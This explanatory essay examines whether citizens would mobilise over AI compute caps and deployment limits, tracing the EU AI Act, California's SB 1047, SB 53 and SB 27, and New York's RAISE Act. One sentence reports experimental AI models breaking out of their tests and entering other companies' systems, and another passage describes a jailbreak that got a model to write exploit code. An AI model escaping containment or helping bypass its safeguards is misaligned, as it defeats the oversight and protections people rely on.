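# Would citizens mobilise over limits on AI computing power and deployment, or leave them to elites?

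## Compute caps, deployment limits and what moves citizens to act

Limits on AI compute and deployment are legal rules on how much computing power a developer may use to build an AI model, and on whether, when, where and for whom the finished model may run. AI regulation first covered computing power in 2023, when a US executive order required companies to report their largest training runs. The European Union followed with its AI Act in 2024, and in December 2026 California legislators introduced bills that would directly slow the most advanced developers.

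Large majorities support strict rules on AI in polls, but few people rank AI among the issues that decide their vote. Officials, experts, companies and organised groups have done most of the drafting. Whether ordinary citizens would mobilise over such limits or leave them to these elites depends partly on what the limits are and partly on how opinions turn into action, which political scientists have studied since long before AI.

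### Thresholds, caps and deployment limits

Compute means the computing power that trains or runs an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing that total with a machine's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second.

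A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. It does not ban anything by itself. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model and manage its risks. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter, but not as a measure of danger. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it, and small firms stay below the threshold because crossing it costs too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and distinguishes compute thresholds from capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, and risk thresholds, which depend on how likely and severe the harm would be. Neither this paper nor Heim and Koessler's work supports basing a high-stakes decision on compute alone.

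A compute cap makes the amount of compute decisive, because it sets a legal maximum on what a developer may use, in total or for a given purpose. Two California bills of December 2026 illustrate the difference between a threshold and a cap. In *RTFB*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads AB 1 as applying safety duties above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and SB 27 as limiting the share of compute that leading developers may use for AI research and development. The argument for such a cap is mostly about the pace of AI development. A cap restricts every developer it covers, whether or not the next model would have done any harm, so someone persuaded by Heim and Koessler could accept a threshold but reject a cap set at the same level.

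Caps and thresholds are easily confused. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international "pause button" on AI, mentions 10^25 FLOP as "an initial ceiling", but crossing it would only bring closer scrutiny, so it is a threshold, not a cap. If a poll used the word "ceiling", most respondents would think of a cap.

A deployment limit governs whether, when, where and to whom a company may release a finished model. SB 27 also contains a limit of this kind. According to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026), it would let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services restrict the deployment of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which several laws define by training compute. A deployment limit can affect anyone who uses the model or was waiting for it, whereas a compute cap binds a handful of developers,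 out of public sight.

### What 10^25 looks like

The training compute of the most common kind of language model can be estimated fairly well as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training text. The factor of six is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to run through the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula to developers who need to know whether they have exceeded a compute threshold.

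Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times a threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of a threshold of 10^26, so the model would trigger duties only under the lower one. The Commission tolerates an error of 30% in such estimates, which would not be enough to move this model across either threshold. Experts disagree about what to include in the total. The Commission counts fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its first large run, and the computation used to generate synthetic data that a developer keeps private. Heim and Koessler would count only the first large run, partly because fine-tuning in 2024 usually added about 1%. That reason has weakened as developers have put more compute into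 the later stages.

A voter could picture 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP more easily as hardware than as a number. It is about 190,000 A100 chips running at full speed for a week, or 20,000 chips for 19 weeks at half their rated speed, which is closer to practice. That at least suggests a large building full of machines. The exponent is less helpful, since 10^25 and 10^26 look nearly alike on the page but differ tenfold. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and at that rate a developer whose latest model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 in roughly nine months.

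*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes two psychological obstacles that seem to apply here. People underestimate exponential growth, even when they are educated and know about the bias, and they engage poorly with information unconnected to their own lives. The paper is about warnings of human extinction and draws its psychology from other fields, so applying it to compute caps is a guess, though a plausible one.

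The compute threshold can also change without any public event. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes with approval that the Commission can revise the AI Act's threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary rule that requires no new law. There are reasonable arguments for lowering the threshold, since developers get more ability out of the same compute each year, and for raising it, which Heim and Koessler would do if models above it turn out to pose little risk. A citizen who wanted the limit to hold would have to follow a specialist argument about a number that is only a proxy. Deployment limits are often easier to keep in mind, because a rule such as "nobody under sixteen may use this chatbot" can be stated without exponents.

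### Latent opinion and unsettled answers

People who cannot picture a compute limit may still have views that politicians ought to fear. V. O. Key Jr., in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), wrote of latent opinion, meaning views that people would express or act on if an event or a campaign raised the issue. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, gives the example of President John F. Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would turn him out of office if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls at the time did not show that voters cared that much about South Vietnam. Kennedy acted on his belief anyway, and Zaller thinks it quite possible that he was right. Latent opinion can therefore shape policy even if nobody marches. But nobody could test Kennedy's belief, and campaigners can claim a latent majority for almost any policy.

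Trippenbach and colleagues provide a small AI example from online search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and the international summit of 2023, then picked up in late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides in which chatbots had played a part. The public could evidently become interested in regulation, although searching for a phrase takes far less commitment than voting on the issue.

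Philip Converse had the opposite worry, that polls record opinions people do not hold. "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964) drew on a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. For members of Congress he estimated 18 in 20. The pattern fitted a public in which some people held firm views and the rest gave answers that varied at random. Answers were steadiest on matters such as school desegregation and jobs, where people could see who stood to gain or lose. They were least steady on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. A compute threshold looks much more like the housing and power question than like desegregation or jobs.

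*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) re-examined the interviews Converse had used and rejected the thesis that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans held true attitudes, arguing that a real attitude can vary somewhat from one interview to the next. Christopher Achen, another critic of Converse, attributed much of the instability in answers to vague questions in 1975. On either account, answers that shift with the wording are a reason for caution, and they are common in AI polling. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple differences in terminology can produce vastly different responses. A large majority for "limits on powerful AI" may include many people who had never considered the matter until the interviewer raised it.

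Converse also described "issue publics", mostly separate minorities who each hold strong views on one narrow subject. A few per cent of the population who care intensely can fill a hearing room or swing a primary election, while a majority with weak views usually does neither.

### Who pays, who gains and who is watching

James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or are spread over many. People organise most readily when each of them has a lot at stake, so this distribution gives some idea of who will mobilise. The AI examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from Wilson.

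| Wilson's type | Who pays | Who gains | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Many | Many | A cap strict enough to make AI services slower and dearer for everyone, in return for less risk to everyone |
| Entrepreneurial | Few | Many | A cap that burdens only the largest developers |
| Client | Many | Few | A tax break for data centres |
| Interest-group | Few | Few | A rule that AI companies must pay publishers for training text |

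Compute thresholds belong almost by design to what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, in which a few bear the burden of a measure and the public benefits. Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage that the burden falls on the best-resourced companies. Wilson expected such measures to struggle, because the companies have strong reason to fight them and the public has little reason to organise unless a skilled advocate stirs it up, as Ralph Nader did over car safety in the 1960s.

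The category is open to dispute. Mowshowitz expects opponents of the California bills to say that such rules shelter the big AI companies from competition, which would make the bills client politics. He replies that those same companies would bear the restrictions. Opponents could also say that a cap will make everyone's software worse. Political scientists use the term "framing" for presenting the same measure through different reasons or consequences, and much of the framing of AI limits is a dispute over which row of the table they belong in.

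In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that corporate managers generally got the rules they wanted. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians had little to gain from mastering it and deferred to the managers, who knew it thoroughly. Business had a harder time on executive pay, which voters did notice. The difference was salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues.

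Trippenbach and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. Because the public ranks AI low among its concerns, they expect policy to favour the technology industry unless somebody mobilises the public. Their paper argues for such mobilisation and should be read with that in mind, but the expectation follows fairly directly from Culpepper's findings.

It may not fit AI perfectly. Managers facing a takeover law wanted much the same thing, whereas AI companies and their staff are divided. Mowshowitz lists researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed one or both of the California bills. When public attention is low, organised minorities other than business can also influence policy. Zaller, revising his earlier theory of public opinion, gives a central place to "policy demanders", the interest groups and activists who focus on particular issues and work through the parties to get the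 policies they want. Encode, an advocacy group, co-sponsored both AB 1 and SB 27. So a policy can go against the industry and still be elite-driven, in the sense that organised groups start and settle it with little action by ordinary citizens.

### Four steps from agreeing to acting

Activation is the step from holding a view to acting on it. Dividing this step into stages helps because people often present evidence about one stage as evidence about another.

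1. Agreeing in a poll. This takes a few seconds and commits the respondent to nothing.
2. Ranking the issue high. Here AI has to compete with prices, health care, war and everything else on a person's mind.
3. Voting on it, which means choosing a candidate or a side in a referendum because of the issue, and would include deserting a candidate one otherwise likes.
4. Giving time or money: signing and carrying petitions, ringing an official's office, donating, joining a protest.

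Research on public attitudes to AI has mostly measured knowledge and beliefs. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, and the great majority of the questions were of this kind. It cautions that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act.

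Even on famous issues, far more people may agree with a position than vote because of it. Zaller cites work by Gabriel Lenz, who found that Americans readily adopt their party leaders' positions but give them little weight when voting. If either American party took up compute caps, its supporters would probably start telling pollsters that they favoured them, but that would be weak evidence that any seat depended on the issue.

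Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) describes a further obstacle to getting people to give time or money. When everyone receives a benefit regardless of who worked for it, each person has a reason to let others do the work. Lower risk from advanced AI is such a benefit. The obstacle is weaker or absent when the issue is a threatened job or a construction site at the end of the road, because fewer people are affected and each has more to lose.

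People do not always take the steps in order. Some will give up their weekends to a cause that has never changed their vote. The later steps demand more of people and so are more convincing signs of commitment, but they can be harder to interpret. A vote for a candidate combines dozens of issues, and somebody who signs a petition against a data centre may be worried about AI, or about noise, water and the electricity bill.

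### When nobody mobilises

Perhaps citizens don't need to mobilise. If governments did what majorities wanted, people could get limits on AI just by supporting them in polls.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested something close to this in "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014). They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether the federal government adopted each one within four years. They then compared the outcomes with the preferences of people on middle incomes and at the 90th percentile of income, and with the positions of major interest groups. Middle-income opinion seemed to matter a good deal when considered alone, but its separate effect fell almost to zero once they controlled for the affluent and the interest groups, both of which kept substantial influence. Change was hard to get whoever wanted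 it, and even proposals supported by 80% of the public were adopted only about 43% of the time.

The evidence in Gilens and Page's paper is too weak to prove that the United States is an oligarchy, although the paper became famous as proof of it. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that middle-income and affluent Americans were on the same side of about nine proposals in ten. Where they differed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the paper's statistical model tends to understate the influence of average citizens. Peter Enns (2015) pointed out that, because preferences overlap so heavily, policy can end up near what the middle wants even if the middle has no independent influence. Gilens and Page accept that the overlap exists, but argue that people who win only when the better-off happen to agree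 with them do not control the result.

The overlap between the views of the affluent and everyone else may be weaker on AI than usual. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025 and found optimism about AI concentrated among men and the better-off. This doesn't show that wealthy people oppose compute caps, and many may favour them, but if the two groups did disagree, the dispute over Gilens and Page would start to matter. Gilens and Page's data also covered only questions asked in national polls. Many of the details that determine how strict a compute limit is, such as which stages of training count towards the total, are unlikely ever to appear in one.

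## Compute limits in law, from the EU AI Act to California's SB 27

Between 2023 and 2026, compute rules expanded from a duty to report large training runs to a proposed cap on the computing power developers may use for research. Ordinary citizens took part mainly through opinion polls, and supporters and opponents of one California bill produced polls with opposite results.

### Reporting duties in Washington and Brussels

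President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data. A company above the threshold could still train and sell its model, but it had to report its safety test results and how it protected the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

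White House staff wrote the order after months of talks with the leading developers, seven of which had made voluntary safety promises that July. Voters played a slightly larger part in ending it. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump did so on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. But neither presidential campaign gave the promise much attention, so the election is very weak evidence of what voters thought about compute reporting.

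The European Union consulted more widely, but at a time when nobody was proposing a compute threshold. In 2020 the European Commission invited comments on its first plans to regulate AI and received 1,215 responses, 406 of them from individuals, in a union of about 450 million people. A compute threshold entered the AI Act late in 2023, after legislators had decided because of ChatGPT that the act needed rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators for the Commission, the Parliament and the member states settled on 10^25 FLOP in closed talks that December. France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace binding duties for such models with codes of conduct. Mistral, a French AI developer, had lobbied for the same change with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it.

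Companies have also led the push to delay the act. In July 2025 more than forty European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause it for two years. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed a "digital omnibus" that would postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants, by up to sixteen months. More than a hundred civil-society organisations objected to the package. The proposal left the 10^25 threshold unchanged, and the duties for the largest models had already begun that August. A European who read that Brussels was delaying its AI law could easily have assumed that the compute rules were delayed too.

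### SB 1047 and the alliances around it

California's SB 1047 used the compute threshold in Biden's order but attached much heavier duties to it. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. Its sponsors, which in California means the outside organisations that propose or promote a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, now called Encode.

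The bill's final version covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered adapted versions if the adapting took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year from 2026, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, so the bill limited deployment as well as setting a compute threshold. California State Assembly staff also listed other provisions in their analysis of an earlier version, including protection for whistleblowers, a public computing cluster named CalCompute, and a requirement that operators of large clusters check their customers' identities.

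Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Elon Musk. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce and the AI scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, and eight other California Democrats in Congress also came out against it, though Wiener was a fellow Democrat.

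Much of the argument was about liability. Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and alter them, and opponents said that no company would do this if it could be held liable for what others did with the altered models. They said this would hurt start-ups and university researchers who rely on free models, even though few of them could ever spend $100 million on training. Supporters replied that the leading companies had already promised to run safety tests and that the bill mostly held them to that promise. In the terms of Wilson's table, the sponsors had written a bill whose costs fell on a few firms, but opponents persuaded many other people that they would bear costs too.

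Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) records. The largest changes, in August, removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and restricted the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Several of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, which then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Senate had passed the original by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day.

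Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to its threshold because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and because it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly warns that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. But this objection could equally have been a reason to add duties for smaller models, and a first filter for finding models that need a closer look does not have to catch every dangerous one.

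The legislature did not try to override the veto, and no sizeable public campaign followed. But Newsom could not stand for governor again, so Californians had no direct way to punish him at the polls.

### The rival polls

The polls available to Newsom when he made his decision gave conflicting results. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, surveyed Californians in July 2024 and found 59% for SB 1047 and 20% against. Its question described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken proper precautions. A poll for the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, found 77% in favour of requiring companies to test their models for safety risks. A poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce found 28% for the bill and 46% against.

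Supporters led by 39 points in the institute's poll and trailed by 18 in the Chamber's. Californians had little time to change their minds between the polls, and most had probably never heard of the bill. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, that small start-ups might be fined tens of millions of dollars for not following orders from bureaucrats, and that companies might take jobs out of California. Supporters called this grossly biased. They pointed out that the bill would apply to a start-up only if it spent $100 million on one model or $10 million on adapting one, and the August amendments removed the agency. Critics of the institute's polls complained that the wording included the bill's purpose but not its costs. Both complaints seem fair, though the Chamber's question was much worse because it misled people about whom the bill covered.

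Daniel Colson, who ran the AI Policy Institute, tried to avoid this problem by writing a poll question with Dean Ball, a policy researcher and one of the bill's best-known critics. The question gave respondents arguments from both sides. A clear majority still supported the bill, and under a third opposed it.

This poll is the best evidence on what Californians thought of SB 1047, because neither side could blame the other for the wording. It suggests that the majority did not depend on leaving out the objections. Still, most respondents first heard of the bill from the question. The poll also measured only agreement, the first of the four steps towards acting, and the pollsters did not ask whether respondents would telephone the governor about the bill.

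### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend something better. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. Wiener used their report in writing a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) describes it as the first American legislation to use a minimum amount of compute to decide which AI systems to regulate. The law replaced the test based on a model's cost with one based on company size, and most duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state. Staff of the California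 State Assembly explain that the law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. SB 53 also kept SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers and its plan for CalCompute.

The legislature dropped the outside audits, the shutdown requirement, the customer checks at computing clusters and the duty of reasonable care that would have exposed developers to lawsuits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Lobbying is probably part of the reason, but the governor had already shown that he would veto the stronger version, and Wiener needed his signature.

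California's threshold, like the AI Act's, can be revised. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The firm says the review is meant to keep the threshold from covering more and more companies as computing gets cheaper.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was similarly weakened at the last stage. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote a bill with a 10^26 threshold, a spending test of $100 million, fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, only after the sponsors had agreed to bring the text close to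 SB 53. By then the federal government was trying to bar state AI laws altogether. The final version has California's $500 million revenue test, no ban on release and a top fine of $3 million. It is stricter than California's law on one point, requiring developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, where SB 53 usually allows 15 days.

A small group of citizens tried and failed to save the stronger bill. In the week before Hochul signed, more than 150 parents urged her to accept it without changes, in a letter organised by two advocacy groups. Some of the parents had lost children after harm that they blamed on chatbots or social media. They had their own painful reason to distrust technology companies, and the RAISE Act was the bill awaiting the governor's decision, so they did not need to care about FLOP to support it.

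| Measure | Compute test | Money test | What follows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | None | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | None | Notification, testing, risk management | In force |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, audits, shutdown ability, liability | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Published safety plan, incident reports | In force |
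| RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Signed, in force from January 2027 |
| SB 27, 2026 | 10^25 | More than $1 billion a year on frontier research | Cap on research compute, waiting period, monthly reports | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |

### SB 27's cap and waiting period

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit how much compute a developer can use, which the first five measures in the table do not. Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, introduced it on the first day of California's new legislative session. The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Becker worries that this could speed up until humans can no longer check what is happening.

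The cap would apply to what the bill calls a "very large frontier developer". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Analyzing SB 27* that such a company must have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous twelve months, counting both compute and staff pay, and must have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

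From 1 April 2027, each of these companies could devote no more than a fixed percentage of its compute to frontier research and development, which includes training new models, running experiments and running the AI agents that now do much of this work. The bill does not yet set the percentage.

Suppose the legislature chose 40%, and a developer with 100 units of compute was using 60 of them for research and 40 for everything else. Research would have to fall from 60 units to 40, a cut of one third:

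(60 − 40) ÷ 60 = 1/3

A cap of 50% would cut the same developer's research by a sixth, and a cap of 20% would cut it by two thirds. A cap of 60% or more would have no effect. SB 27 leaves the percentage blank, so voters cannot yet tell whether it would restrict research severely or hardly at all.

The cap limits research to a share of a developer's total compute, so the amount allowed rises as the total grows. The developer in the example could keep its 60 units of research if it bought another 50 units and used them to serve customers, because 60 is 40% of 150. If its total compute doubled every year, it would reach 150 units in about seven months. Its research would then be back to the old level, though still well below what it would have been without the cap. In the meantime, the 20 units taken from research could go to running existing models. Users might therefore find AI services faster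 or cheaper at first, and notice the cap's drawbacks only later, when new models arrived more slowly. If so, a poll question warning of slower and more expensive AI would describe this cap poorly, at least in the short run.

The second limit is a waiting period, similar to one Anthropic has adopted for itself. It starts when a developer last changes a new model's weights. Until it ends, the developer may train and evaluate the model, use it for safety and security work, and serve it to customers. The developer may not use the model to automate its own frontier research, or use the model's output to significantly improve how it designs and trains frontier models. The length of the wait is blank too.

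Customers would not notice this limit, because the public could use a new model before the company's own researchers could. It is an odd deployment limit and a hard one to campaign for, because nobody would visibly lose anything and outsiders could not easily check whether the company was complying.

If the bill passed in this form, the strictness of both limits would depend on quarterly reviews by the California Office of Emergency Services, an agency better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires. From July 2027 the agency could also restrict the rate of progress in other ways, or set a minimum share of compute for safety work. Before acting it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Developers would publish monthly reports on their models' abilities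 and on how they divide up their compute.

### The loopholes its supporters name

Lifland and colleagues want SB 27 to pass, and they have advised the Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors. They also give the most detailed account so far of how a company might escape the bill. They favour a slowdown, so nearly all their complaints are that the bill is too weak.

Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its AI research with models just under the threshold, which would be free of the waiting period and perhaps of the cap. Developers keep getting more ability from the same compute, so they think a new model below the threshold may already be better than an older, larger one that has waited several months. Because SB 27 uses the threshold to define a cap, a company that stays below it might avoid the limit altogether. That would be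 a much stronger incentive than under the AI Act, where staying below 10^25 FLOP avoids some paperwork and testing.

The $1 billion test has a similar weakness, because it counts only spending on models above the threshold. A company that moved enough of its research to smaller models might drop out of the regulated group. Another could leave the research to start-ups, which could use the big developers' newest models without a cap or a wait, and then find ways to bring the results back in-house.

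Compliance with the cap is also difficult to measure. The bill sets the cap in terms of operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. Many AI chips can perform about twice as many operations a second when they work with less precise numbers, so the same hour of work can count as more or fewer operations depending on the method. A developer with several types of chip could also assign research to whichever chips made its research share look lowest. Independent evaluators would not have to verify the monthly reports until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap began, and the regulator would have no power to audit before then.

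Only the attorney general could enforce the law. The fine for each violation could reach the greater of $1 million a day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, but that percentage is also blank. The missing figure matters a great deal because a company spending billions on research might accept a fine of $1 million a day to stay ahead.

Timing could defeat the bill even if the drafters closed every gap. Lifland and colleagues each see at least a 50% chance that AI systems will outperform the best human researchers by the end of 2027, and one of them sees a 50% chance by May. A California statute ordinarily takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes, so an April start would require two thirds of each house to vote to make it urgent, as well as unusual speed. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the bill could achieve a delay of perhaps a year, which they call quite optimistic.

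Some people who are sympathetic to regulation doubt the method. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but says he would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He also reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, likes other parts of the bill but worries about capping compute as a fraction.

### Who pushed SB 27, and where the public was

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsor the bill. Mowshowitz notes that Bonta's department co-sponsors only a handful of bills a year, so his backing for both SB 27 and AB 1 is a strong signal. Both bills carry out recommendations from a report the Newsom administration published in November, and in places go further. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 by lowering its threshold to 10^25 and placing outside evaluators inside the largest developers. Leathley (2026) reports in *California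 lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that lawmakers had questioned AI company executives and experts at a hearing in October.

Becker also began his case for the bill with the companies, saying at the press conference on 7 December that his discussions with them had shown how "terrified" they were of where AI was heading, White reports. He then mentioned risks to jobs, the economy and the environment, which voters are more likely to recognise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside him, urged Governor-elect Xavier Becerra to make the bill a priority. These were mostly insiders trying to persuade other insiders, which is normal when a bill is new.

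White, Focal News, Lifland and colleagues, and Mowshowitz do not mention any poll on SB 27, petition or organised campaign by ordinary citizens. They all wrote within two days of the bill's introduction, so these may still follow. Some people in San Francisco had protested about AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) carried a picture from a protest at Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public, when police made arrests. But there is no sign that anyone had yet protested for a limit on research compute.

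If pollsters ask about SB 27, they can choose from several existing descriptions. Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents it as consumer protection. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* uses the phrase "speed limits". KTVU lists a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI among the aims of the whole package, along with stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, though "moratorium" fits a companion bill, SB 11, better than SB 27. Given the experience of SB 1047, "speed limit" and "moratorium" would probably get different answers.

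Few companies would pay for SB 27, but they are important to the state. Walters (2026) points out in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* that politicians who want to be tougher on AI also rely on the tax revenue from its stock-market gains. A cap that lowered those gains could cause a shortfall in the budget for schools and health care. An opponent could then tell voters that they would pay for the bill too, much as the Chamber of Commerce warned them of job losses in 2024.

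Citizens may have influenced SB 27 without knowing that it existed. In September neither candidate for governor would commit to the AI safety guidelines that Newsom had just set out, according to LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that by December, after the election, Becerra was backing new AI rules, though that is not a promise to sign SB 27. Walters describes a wider rebellion among voters over AI and data centres, and a politician who had just seen it might well expect a tough bill to be popular. This would be an example of latent opinion, as Kennedy's fears about Vietnam were.

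The other explanation is that officials acted without pressure from voters. OpenAI's experimental models had broken out of their tests that summer and got into other companies' systems, and Bonta sued the company over it in November. Newsom had issued his guidelines well before anybody voted. The dates fit either explanation, and the incidents may have alarmed both officials and voters.

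## Deployment limits imposed by governments and companies

SB 27 was still a bill in December 2026, but federal officials, AI companies and school districts had already kept people from using AI models. Once a limit takes effect, somebody loses something on a known date, which makes it easier to see who minds.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off both models from every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

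The order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. American law can also treat giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality on the spot, so by the evening it had switched both models off for everyone, including American citizens, whom the order did not restrict.

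The Commerce Department imposed the controls on national security grounds, but its letter gave no details. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the department did not immediately respond to questions, so the public first heard the reasons for the controls from Anthropic, the company subject to them. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

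Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If that is right, the order deprived attackers of very little. Anthropic had an obvious stake in the result, though several outside security experts agreed with it.

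The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon researchers' technique. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, which makes the product slightly more restrictive. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Users took no part in these negotiations, whose outcome Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

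### Security chiefs object and most people have no opinion

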